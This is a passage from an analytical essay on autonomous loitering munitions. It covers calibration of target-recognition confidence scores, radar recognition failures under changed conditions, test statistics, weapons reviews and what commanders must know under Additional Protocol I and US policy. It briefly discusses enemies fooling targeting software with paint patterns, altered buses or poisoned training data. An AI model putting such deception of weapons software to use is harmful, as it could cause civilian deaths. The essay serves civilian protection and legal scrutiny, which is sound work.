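*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks made fewer mistakes than older ones but had less trustworthy confidence scores. It recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax step. If engineers divide the raw crossroads scores by 2, they become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence score for armoured vehicle falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Armoured vehicle still has the highest score, so the identification is unchanged, but a munition with a minimum of 0.90 would no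 longer attack. An officer therefore learns little from a minimum score unless she also knows that the engineers haven't changed the correction since they set the minimum.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The recent networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores suggested. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the photographs correctly, but its scores differed from its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to under two points.

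An underconfident weapon is safer than an overconfident one, because its errors mostly let targets escape, while an overconfident weapon's errors kill civilians. The standard measure of calibration averages the size of the gaps between a weapon's confidence and its accuracy but ignores their direction, so a reviewer who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the weapon is underconfident or overconfident.

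A modern munition will not necessarily err on the safe side. Hekler and colleagues found that their results for everyday photographs did not carry over well to four collections of medical images, which had fewer images and only a few categories. Military collections probably resemble the medical ones in this respect. The researchers also tested the networks on photographs that had been blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Degradation generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, and on the worst images temperature scaling worsened the calibration of a network called EVA.

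Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Combining the outputs of several networks improved calibration, and so did starting from a large network already trained on other images. But methods that improved calibration in changed conditions often made it worse in familiar ones. Engineers may therefore have to choose whether a weapon's scores are most trustworthy on the test range or in places where it hasn't been tested.

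### When conditions differ from the training data

Changed conditions can make identifications much less accurate, as well as affecting the calibration of the scores. Some of the clearest evidence comes from radar, which can produce images of the ground at night and through cloud. Since the 1990s researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the images.

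In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much of that success depends on the vehicles. He blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on the frames. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness and traced it to the ground, which is the same in the training and test images, so a network can score well by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle.

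Shaya then used a newer collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. A network trained in two simple settings identified 96.8% of vehicles in other images from those settings, but only 22.8% in three more cluttered settings. When he showed it only the vehicles, the figure rose to 30.8%, so the background accounted for a small part of the drop. A network that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%.

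These are one researcher's results, and they do not mean that a weapon would be wrong three times in four. The network had to pick one of 40 models, and confusing two makes of lorry would not matter in a munition designed to attack tanks. But a tester who had seen only the 96.8% score would not have known that the score could fall to 22.8%.

Recognition also depends on the angle of view. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from one elevation angle. The networks scored between 83% and 89% at that angle, but averaged 58% at an angle 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. If a camera has a similar weakness, a munition could recognise a vehicle well while circling but poorly once it starts to dive. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists other difficulties, including camouflage, partly hidden vehicles and changes in a vehicle's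 configuration.

Simulated training images can also create a large gap. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real ones, the networks identified only 11% to 26% of the vehicles correctly, little better than guessing. After the researchers added heavy random noise to the training images, the networks identified 73% to 92% correctly. So engineers can close much of the gap if they have real images to discover it with.

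Changed conditions may make a weapon miss targets rather than engage the wrong objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an object detector for driving whose thresholds engineers had set using images like those it was trained on. On unfamiliar images, it erred mostly by missing objects. A munition with the same tendency would miss tanks in bad weather, which a commander might accept. But the finding concerns one detector in traffic, so it does not show that a munition in fog won't mistake a bus for a tank.

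An alarm can stop the munition from attacking when an image looks unlike the network's training data. Rainey and colleagues tested one that measures how far an image's list of numbers lies from those of the training images. In the four networks they examined closely, it flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without added noise, although the networks still identified most of those correctly. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real images, on which the networks made more mistakes. They concluded that such an alarm cannot measure whether the network is performing well. It could still be worth having, but the identifications it lets through may still be wrong.

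The munition's own confidence scores are also a poor warning. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the signals they receive differ from their training data, so their average confidence overstates their accuracy. To measure the munition's real accuracy, someone has to identify the objects it scored, which is difficult behind enemy lines, especially after the munition has destroyed them.

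### What 300 trials without an error can show

If testers show the finished munition 300 civilian vehicles and it would not have attacked any of them, they can by convention say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is no higher than about 1%. They cannot conclude that the rate is zero, because a munition with a 1% rate would pass the same test about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

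One clean test cannot establish a very low error rate. A munition with an error rate of 0.5% would still pass about 22% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence against that rate.

When a test produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. The rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 trials without an error, or about 0.1% after 3,000. One error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and testers would need roughly 470 trials with only that one error to bring it back to 1%.

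In the invented example, the munition attacks nine of the 900 civilian vehicles at the middle setting, a false-positive rate of 1%. At the strict setting it attacks one of the 900. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would have to test the munition on about 2,700 civilian vehicles without it attacking any.

To measure false engagements, testers also need to show the munition vehicles it should not attack, because showing it 300 tanks measures only its detection rate. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but Shaya notes that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. If testers take radar images of ten buses from 30 directions each, they have 300 images but perhaps not much more information than ten trials would give. After ten trials without an error, the real false engagement rate could still be about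 26%.

Testers also must not choose the threshold after seeing the results. If they try 20 settings on the same 300 vehicles and report one that made no mistakes, they have partly selected a lucky result. The US Department of Defense tries to prevent this by separating the data. Developers use one set to train a network and another to tune it, while independent testers keep a third set that the developers never see. The third set must include examples unlike the training data.

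More trials in the same desert reduce uncertainty about the munition's error rate there, but not in a wet forest, where the rate may be different. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes the same point about a rifle, which has no single probability of jamming because it jams more often in sand than in a laboratory. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading trials over many conditions, but then they have fewer trials for each one. If they divide 300 civilian vehicles equally among ten combinations of terrain and weather, each combination gets 30. Even if the munition makes no errors in one combination, its error rate there could still be nearly 10%.

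Simulation can supply the missing trials cheaply. The US Department of Defense recommends it for rare and dangerous conditions, but requires testers to verify that the simulation matches real conditions. If it doesn't, 3,000 simulated trials may show only how well the munition recognises simulated buses.

### Deception, updates and learning

A trial estimates how often errors occur when nobody is trying to cause them. If one paint pattern in 10,000 would fool the software, testers will probably never come across it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every vehicle.

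An enemy will usually want its tanks to look harmless, which lowers the detection rate. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, also describes altering a bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. An enemy might do this to make the other side waste munitions or kill civilians. The US Department of Defense instructs testers to include such tricks in live-fire tests, along with attempts to corrupt the training data. These tests can show that the munition resists the tricks the testers thought of, but they cannot provide an error rate for new ones, because the enemy decides how often to use them.

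Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the 300 trials tested the old version. Retraining a network can change its behaviour even if the engineers keep the same method. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, networks that differed only in their random starting values scored between 73% and 92% on real images.

An update can also raise average accuracy while making particular vehicles harder to recognise. Shaya gave a network training images from a new angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. Its accuracy on the omitted types at that angle was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle, and it mistook most of the omitted vehicles for types that had such images. If an update to the munition added many images of armoured vehicles but none of a local make of lorry, the lorry might become more likely to draw an attack even though the munition's average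 accuracy had improved.

Lawyers disagree about when a change calls for another weapons review. Buchan thinks only a material change does. He would not require a new review if a drone were made lighter to save fuel, but he would if defensive cyber software gained the ability to pursue attackers on their own networks. Australia intends to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole service life. A retrained network falls between Buchan's examples, because the munition still has the same job. It should probably count as a material change unless new tests show that the error rates have not changed, since those rates were part of the reason for approving the weapon.

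Software that keeps learning after the armed forces field it is in effect updated continuously, with no testing between updates. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification no longer provides certainty once such a weapon meets conditions absent from its tests. Camouflage and electronic warfare could then cause more than a single mistake, because they would also distort the data from which the weapon learns.

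Most AI systems do not learn in this way. Areej mentions a report that Ukrainian forces used ten drones in 2026 that found and attacked targets after the drones lost their communications link. She also mentions a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia and apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. She does not claim that either kind of drone adapted to what it detected.

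If a system adapts, armed forces could freeze its software before each mission and test the frozen version, or let it learn only in training and send out updates after new trials. Either approach gives up some of the advantage of adapting quickly. The US Department of Defense requires testers to support monitoring of fielded systems, including ways to disengage them or return to an earlier version. Its test manual concentrates on networks trained on labelled examples and expressly does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

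### From the test range to the weapons review

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that lawyers reviewing a weapon must foresee what it will do in its normal or expected use. They depend on testers for most of what they know about its errors. Pump Court Chambers' *Compliance is proved not asserted*, an article by a British barrister, says that a legal review is only as good as what it is based on.

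Buchan says reviewers need not be technical experts, but they must understand the test results, the computer modelling, the weapon's likely effects and how the developers trained the system. If a private company built the weapon, reviewers may have to question the company's staff. In the United States, the test plan for a military AI system must include the system's accuracy, precision and recall. It must also contain a "model card", which briefly describes the network's abilities, limits and performance in different conditions, and a "data card", which records where the data came from.

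Precision and recall are more useful than accuracy, but reviewers still need to know the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the test. Suppose testers run the invented munition at its middle setting on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles. It would attack about 400 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 1% of its engagements would be wrong. Over the road with nine civilian vehicles for every military one, about 10% of engagements would be wrong for the same munition at the same setting.

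Good results also don't show why the weapon succeeded. Buchan worries that without a technical explanation, a record of distinguishing civilians from combatants may owe more to luck than to judgement. Shaya's experiment with the blanked-out vehicles shows that this can happen. A reviewer who saw only the 99% result would have approved the network. Asking the testers to repeat the trial with the vehicles removed would have revealed that the network could achieve much of that result by recognising the ground. If the experts cannot convince the reviewers that the system is predictable and secure, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as limiting it to stable surroundings or keeping it under direct human control.

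Some of this evidence may never reach the commander. Suppose, in another invented case, that testers show the munition 900 civilian vehicles, including 30 tractors, and it would attack nine of the tractors and none of the other vehicles. The testers' full results would show a false-positive rate of 30% for tractors and zero for everything else, but a summary for the reviewers might report only the overall rate of 1%. The reviewers might then approve the munition for use against armoured vehicles outside towns, where the tractors are, and the commander might receive only the approval. Each step is understandable, since the complete test data would be too much to send to a battalion headquarters, but the commander would not learn how often the munition mistakes tractors for targets.

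Secrecy makes such losses harder to notice. Buchan reports that states usually conduct reviews in secret and often classify the results. Officers below a certain level may therefore see the conditions on a weapon's use but not the findings that explain them. An officer who does not know why a condition exists may misjudge a case that its wording does not cover.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a record that would stay with each weapon from design to deployment, so that everyone responsible for the weapon could consult the same information. It would list the known risks, the questions that arose in testing, the limitations that operators and commanders need to learn about, and how they might misuse the weapon. The tractors would belong in it. But none of its eleven headings covers the threshold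 at which testers measured the errors or the version of the software they tested, so a commander could find a correct error figure there and apply it to a munition with a different setting.

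## What a commander has to know about the weapon

An artillery officer knows how far a shell will fly and how close to her own troops it can safely land. A commander needs similar knowledge of an autonomous weapon, such as its range, warhead power and blast radius. Schmitt and Thurnher add that she must understand "the subjective values embedded in it".

### What an embedded value is

An embedded value is somebody's judgement about what matters, or how much risk is acceptable, built into the weapon as a setting. Testers can check whether the loitering munition has a range of 40 kilometres, but not whether 0.80 is the right minimum score, because that depends on how bad it is to destroy a farmer's tractor compared with letting a tank escape. Given the same test results, one competent official could choose 0.80 and another 0.95.

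The doubt threshold is the most obvious embedded value, and a limit on civilian harm is another. Others are harder to notice. If the software treats a small figure as a possible child, someone has decided how strongly size should count against an attack. Engineers training the software can penalise it more for attacking a bus than for missing a tank, or penalise both mistakes equally. Someone also decides whether to label a pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to it as an armoured vehicle in the training images. Each of these choices affects what the munition attacks, but an operator may find none of them in its menus.

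Somebody knows what a weapon's doubt threshold is set to and can tell the commander. She therefore doesn't have to rely on the assumption the philosopher Nathan Wood makes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), that makers acting in good faith will generally choose strict settings, though that may be a fair guess about a well-run programme.

### What to ask before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher's account of the deployment decision implies a checklist for commanders, although they do not provide one. A commander who does not know any one of the six items below could make a wrong decision.

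1. The commander needs to know the threshold and who set it, or she cannot decide whether to accept the munition's tolerance of doubt. People set thresholds for different reasons. An official may have weighed the harm to civilians, a manufacturer may have wanted an impressive detection rate, and an engineer may never have changed the default. This is harder to find out when an army buys its software ready-made. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists off-the-shelf technology among the reasons why commanders in Ukraine and Gaza have difficulty understanding their systems. If nobody asks, the official and the commander may each rely on the other's caution. He chooses a permissive setting because he expects commanders to keep the munition away from civilians, and she sends it down a busy road because she expects the setting to protect them.

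2. Every threshold rests on assumptions about the battlefield. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area, so a munition with a threshold chosen for heavy fighting may be reasonable to use only there. Under the balancing formula, 0.80 is the limit when a wrong attack does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If officials had in mind a lorry with a driver and a passenger, 0.80 becomes too permissive once refugees start travelling along the road in buses. A commander who doesn't know what the officials assumed may keep using the munition after their assumption has stopped being true.

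3. An overall error rate does not tell her where to send the munition, because it may make most of its mistakes with one kind of object. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibrations of heavy vehicles, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* warns that they may attack construction or farm machinery. With separate rates for the objects likely to be in the area, she can draw the search area around a building site. Without them, she may draw it straight across one.

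4. The test conditions help her decide whether the figures apply today. Glare from snow can interfere with optical sensors, thick foliage can hide a vehicle's heat, and a sandstorm can make a weapon unreliable within an hour, according to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. The position of a vehicle can matter too. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article by a robotics professor who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, showed how recognition software could fail on a simulated school bus, scooter and fire engine in unusual poses. A bus on its side is rare in everyday driving but, the professor pointed out, typical of a battlefield. Software has improved since 2019, but a commander still needs to know whether anyone tested hers on overturned vehicles.

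5. If she can adjust the munition, she needs to know until when. Suppose she wrongly believes that the operator can raise the threshold in flight. She may then launch before a report on refugees arrives, planning to correct the setting afterwards. Schmitt and Thurnher also warn about weapons programmed with a "pattern of life" analysis, a study of how people in an area normally move about, which may be out of date when the weapon attacks. She should ask what the weapon can change without her as well. They imagine one that accepts more civilian harm when it detects a concentration of tanks, so a commander who approved a limit of one civilian death might in effect have approved three.

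6. Finally, she needs to know what the munition does when it is uncertain or loses its radio link. The Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, as Devitt (2023) explains in *Meaningful Human Command*. That is only possible with a working link. A munition might instead keep hunting. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that autonomous military systems may act where communications are unavailable, and faster than a commander can intervene. A commander who expects the munition to stop when the enemy jams it may launch it into an area where it will carry on alone. She should also find out what happens to the warhead if the munition runs out of fuel before finding a target.

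### Whether she also has to know why

All six items concern what the munition does and who decided it should do that. A commander who knows them has a functional understanding of the weapon. She can have this without a technical understanding, which is knowing how the software turns an image into a score. People disagree about whether functional understanding is enough. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that there are no clear guidelines on how much commanders must understand.

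Wood thinks functional understanding is enough for the simpler autonomous weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Most of these, including anti-radiation missiles, contain no AI. Soldiers learn in training when such weapons work and when they don't, without having to become engineers. His *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an autonomous weapon after launch to a guided missile following its program or a shell following its trajectory.

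In one of his hypothetical cases, a commander can attack an enemy command centre with either a bomb or an armed autonomous drone. The bomb would kill everyone inside, including between five and ten civilians. The drone is known to mistake people holding mops or brooms for riflemen, and people holding telephone receivers for gunmen, and she expects it to kill between three and five civilians. That is enough for her to compare the two weapons, and finding out which feature of a mop misleads the software would not help her.

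Wood extends the argument to weapons whose software is opaque, meaning people cannot follow how it reaches its results. If nobody is watching when the munition attacks, an explanation cannot be read in time to stop it. An explanation written before launch would have to cover every combination of angle, temperature and light in which the munition might encounter a vehicle. It would be too long to use, and a shortened version might leave out the combination that matters.

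Explanations can also be misleading. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky". It then highlighted almost the same parts as evidence that the dog was a flute. Someone who saw only the first picture might have concluded that the software was using the right parts of the image.

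Others want commanders to understand more. Wood reports that the ICRC and the US Department of Defense both count explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. A contributor to the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argued that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be morally and legally responsible for deploying it. In the Australian defence article *Own Domain Awareness*, Carroll asks whether commanders can remain accountable if they cannot see the logic behind life-and-death decisions.

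Their best argument is that the comparison with artillery fails for conditions nobody has tested. A gunner who knows where a shell lands at 10 and 20 kilometres can work out where it will land at 15, because physics connects range, wind and propellant. No comparable theory connects an image to a neural network's score. The professor in Technology and Society wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to predict when vision software would misidentify something. Shaya's radar experiments suggest the problem remains, since his network got most vehicles wrong once the surroundings changed. Error rates therefore describe the places where testers tried the munition. To judge whether they also apply in an untested valley, the commander would need to know whether the software responds to the vehicle or to the ground beneath it.

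Some critics go further and argue that machine learning makes weapons inherently unpredictable. In a UN report that Wood quotes, Arthur Holland Michel gives the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Nobody can say exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He thinks the important question is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to what it might find.

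Wood compares such weapons to combat dogs to show that this is possible with an opaque system. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but its handler can usually predict what it will do, and can do so better than an animal psychologist who has never worked with it. Wood says he can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before Wood stops him. A stranger couldn't tell the six apart, even with a written description of each.

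The comparison shows that someone can predict an opaque system, but it gives less reason to think a commander can predict the munition. A handler spends years with one dog and is usually nearby when it works. A commander may be using this type of munition for the first time, and it flies out of sight and destroys itself if it succeeds. A software update can also change the munition's behaviour without changing its name. Wood wants dedicated handlers who train with a system from its development onwards. That would help with a large armed drone that flies many missions, but an army can hardly assign a handler to each of hundreds of munitions.

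Armies also delegate to people, whose minds nobody can inspect. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from mission command, in which a leader states her goal and the acceptable risk, then lets her subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that humans will increasingly command autonomous systems instead of controlling them in detail, though they think some principles of mission command apply to machines only in certain contexts. Their comparison supports functional understanding, because the Australian doctrine they use bases trust partly on competence at the assigned task. It also makes the first item on the list more important, because in mission command the leader sets the acceptable risk, whereas a commander with a fixed-threshold munition accepts a level of risk that someone else chose.

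Wood is right that an explanation of each attack would not help a commander who has to decide before the munition has found anything. Such explanations are more useful to engineers, and to investigators afterwards. But knowing the reason for a known failure can help her predict others. Suppose the munition often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, and the testers suspect that the software confuses a raised front loader with a gun barrel. She can then expect similar mistakes with mobile cranes and lorries carrying pipes, even if nobody has tested those. Without that explanation, she might send the munition over a building site full of cranes.

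The testers' explanation might be as misleading as the picture of the husky, so they should check it by showing the munition cranes, and tractors without loaders. They can then give the commander the results as further error rates, which she can use without knowing anything about neural networks. Functional understanding is therefore enough for her if somebody with technical understanding has found the causes of the munition's failures. If nobody has, she has little basis for using it in conditions that differ much from the tests.

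### Relying on testers and lawyers

A commander cannot run 900 trials herself, so she has to rely on other people for most of what she knows about the munition, just as pilots trust mechanics and gunners trust the factory that filled the shell. The professor in Technology and Society would give such trust a larger role by replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons with "meaningful human certification", partly because people under time pressure make bad decisions. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, the makers and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do.

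The professor thinks that the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. Errors occur only when a person picks the wrong target or enters it incorrectly. In 1999, a mistake of this kind led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The CIA had supplied coordinates meant for a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. No certificate for the bombs, however thorough, would have prevented this, because the error came from faulty maps and the review process failed to catch it.

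The professor wrote in 2019 that nobody yet knew how to certify weapons that depend on machine learning for use against moving targets. Such a certificate may also be hard to check. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes military AI as a double black box, because the software is opaque and military secrecy keeps outsiders from verifying claims about it. The professor wanted to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they would have to prove their weapons safe. A commander can do little about any of this on the day of the launch, but she can ask whether the people who signed the certificate also built the weapon.

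Even a certificate prepared honestly and competently covers only part of the commander's decision. The testers can tell her that the munition attacks three tractors in ten, but not whether there are tractors on the road this morning. The lawyers can tell her what conditions they attached to its use, but somebody has to notice when those conditions no longer hold. Wood (2026) gives the example of a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat worked as intended, but the owner, who knew what it would do, failed to consider the visitor.

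A commander who relies on a certificate does not understand the weapon well enough if she cannot tell whether a change on the battlefield affects that certificate. Suppose snow falls overnight, or the harvest begins. If she knows that the testers worked on dry ground and that the munition mistakes tractors for targets, she can see that either event is a reason to reconsider the launch. If she knows only that experts approved the munition, she has no reason to call them. She may still be right to trust them about what they examined, but she is now also relying on their approval in conditions it may not cover.

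Having a person approve each attack would not solve this problem. Wood points out that an operator may press the button for every shot and still not understand the weapon or the situation well enough. He also worries that explainability could become a "check box" that officers treat as permission to use a weapon even when no one involved can predict its behaviour. Officers could easily treat a certificate the same way.

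Devitt proposes a more demanding process, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. Before an autonomous system is deployed, the people with authority over it would write an "advance control directive", without time pressure and with expert advice. They would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down very fast systems so that people could work through each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people stayed alert. A commander who had watched the munition choose among 200 simulated vehicles would know things about it that are not in any certificate.

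Devitt describes only a method and leaves the legal requirements and operational limits to each directive. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while a commander accepts them on behalf of strangers. But the process would help the patrol leader who has two minutes to decide whether to launch, because she could learn months earlier how the munition tends to behave. Her headquarters could also restrict her to places and settings it had already considered. If commanders were involved even earlier, they could influence the embedded values. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) argues that human agency has to be built in from before a system's development to the review after its use.

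### Two briefings

Suppose a brigade commander wants to stop enemy armoured vehicles from using a valley road, and her staff propose the loitering munition. A one-page briefing covering the list might read as follows.

> The weapon is a loitering munition with a range of 40 km and fuel for two hours, and its blast can kill people within 25 metres. It runs software version 4.2, the version the testers used. It attacks at a score of 0.80 or higher, a threshold that the procurement office chose and nobody here has changed. The office expected heavy fighting, little civilian traffic, and one or two people in any civilian vehicle hit by mistake. The fighting here is heavy, but farmers are bringing in the harvest. In tests at 0.80, the weapon would have attacked 80 of 100 armoured vehicles, 9 of 30 tractors, none of 40 buses, and none of 830 cars and lorries. The testers had few buses, so the real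 rate for buses could be as high as 7%. The weapon confuses raised front loaders with gun barrels, and we expect it to do the same with cranes. There are about 5 enemy armoured vehicles and 20 tractors on the road this morning, so if the test rates hold here, about six attacks in ten would hit a tractor. The tests took place in daylight, on dry ground and in clear weather. Nobody has tested the weapon at night, in rain or on overturned vehicles, and we expect rain after 14:00. Before launch, the operator can raise the threshold to 0.95, at which the weapon would have attacked 50 of the armoured vehicles, 1 tractor and nothing else in the tests. After launch she can only recall it, and only while the link holds. The enemy is jamming the eastern half of the valley. The weapon keeps searching if a score is below the threshold or if it loses the link, and it can still attack without the link.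 When fuel runs low, it disarms itself and lands. Legal approval is for use against armoured vehicles outside towns.

The commander can read this in two or three minutes and see that she should not launch the munition over the farms at 0.80. At 0.95, about one attack in five would still hit a tractor if the test rates held. She might ask for a search area away from the fields, or for a surveillance drone to find the armoured vehicles first. Waiting until the tractors have gone home would mean using the munition in the rain or at night, when nobody knows how well it works. Having these figures would help, even though some officers might misread them.

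The other briefing is for the same munition on the same morning.

> Loitering munition. Approved, 99% accurate.

Both claims have a basis. The lawyers did approve it for use outside towns, where the farms are. The 99% comes from the 900 civilian vehicles in the test, 891 of which the munition would have left alone. Its accuracy was strictly 97.1%, once the testers also counted the armoured vehicles it missed. But correcting the figure would not help the commander much, because she would still not know about the tractors.

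## What existing rules require commanders and operators to know

No treaty entitles the brigade commander to the long briefing or requires her to ask for it if she gets the short one. Lawyers can derive part of a duty to know from Additional Protocol I, although its negotiators had other weapons in mind. Some armed forces have added their own policies. Diplomats in Geneva have twice drafted a clause that comes close to such a duty, and removed it from the text both times.

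### What follows from the duty to verify

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective. An artillery officer can study drone footage of her target before she fires, but the brigade commander can't, because the munition will find its target only after it is launched. Before launch, she can only check how reliably its software identifies armoured vehicles in a place like this valley, and whether the valley contains anything the software tends to confuse with them.

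Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon without already knowing that everything in the search area is military breaches the article, unless the software can verify targets on her behalf. Defenders of these weapons have to argue that it can, but she can hardly rely on the software without knowing how well it verifies them. The reading of Article 57 that makes autonomous weapons lawful therefore also creates a duty to know about their errors, which answers the objection that the article covers only targets and not error rates.

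Other parts of the article lead to the same result more directly. A commander must choose weapons that limit civilian harm, and she cannot compare the munition with a guided missile unless she knows how often each hits the wrong thing. The duty to call off an attack also applies to the operator at the radio link, because its wording is not limited to people who plan or decide on attacks. The operator therefore has to know whether, how and until when she can recall the munition.

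The argument also applies to at least one state outside the Protocol, the United States, whose manual requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

Article 57 requires commanders to find out only what they feasibly can. A headquarters with a day to prepare can telephone the testers, but a patrol leader with two minutes cannot. Secrecy also limits what is feasible. If an army classifies the test results for tractors above a commander's level, she cannot feasibly read them, so the article requires less knowledge of commanders whose army tells them less. An army that withheld the results to reduce what its commanders must know would probably be neglecting the constant care for civilians that Article 57 also requires, but the article contains no specific rule about what the army must pass on.

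The existing rules do not specify which figures a commander needs or how good those figures must be. She needs to know who set the doubt threshold, and what harm they had in mind, only if she cannot judge the risk without that information. Engineers and testers who finished their work years before the war are unlikely to count as people planning the attack. Article 36, which governs weapons reviews, requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use, but not to send its findings to the officer who will use the weapon.

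### Legal advice and instruction

Article 82 requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. A lawyer has to know what the munition does to advise on it. If nobody has told him about the tractors, he cannot tell the brigade commander that the harvest is a reason to reconsider the launch. A state that takes Article 82 seriously should therefore give its lawyers the test results.

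However, the article concerns legal advice and does not require an engineer at headquarters, although an engineer might be more useful than a lawyer at launch. It also does not require commanders to ask for legal advice or follow it, and the phrases "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" allow states to leave junior officers without a lawyer.

Article 87 obliges states to require commanders, according to their level of responsibility, to ensure that those under their command know their obligations under the Conventions and the Protocol. Commanders must also prevent and report breaches. Suppose an operator knows that she must call off an attack on a tractor, but wrongly believes that the munition stops searching when it loses its link. She lets it fly into the jammed half of the valley, where it attacks a tractor that she could have saved by recalling the munition earlier. She knew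 the law but not how to obey it with this weapon, and her commander would have had to understand the munition to instruct her properly.

That argument goes beyond the wording of Article 87, which mentions awareness of legal obligations but not equipment. The Protocol's other express requirements of knowledge also concern the law. Article 83 requires authorities responsible for applying the Protocol in wartime to be fully acquainted with its text. Article 87 also covers only people under the commander's control. If the munition mistakes a raised front loader for a gun barrel, there may be no subordinate whose breach she should have prevented, so any failure on her part lies in the decision to launch.

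### American and British policy

National policies can be more specific. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2012 version called for training that would let operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions. "Functioning" could mean how the munition behaves or how its software works, so it is unclear whether the directive called for functional or technical understanding.

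Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the old version of the Pentagon's policy, annotated the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The policy's central requirement is still that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." American diplomats have also relied on this phrase at the UN.

The old directive required measures such as testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to counter it. The new one requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no number of error-free trials can rule out errors. But approval now means that somebody has decided how much uncertainty to accept, and a commander needs to know how much. The directive does not give a figure. It makes the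 under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work that includes setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help settle how safe a weapon must be before approval.

The new version also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the area its commander intends, while the old one mentioned only the time. A weapon that cannot do this must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Scharre takes this to mean that the department cannot field a weapon with no limits in time or space. A commander can therefore expect any weapon she receives to have both limits, but she still has to find out what they are.

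The updated directive also requires a weapon's technology and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Those personnel must be able to explain the technology and data, but the requirement does not oblige them to explain either to the commander. If the department counted only its engineers as relevant, it could meet the requirement while the commander received the two-line briefing. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive now incorporates, have the same weakness. They require relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it.

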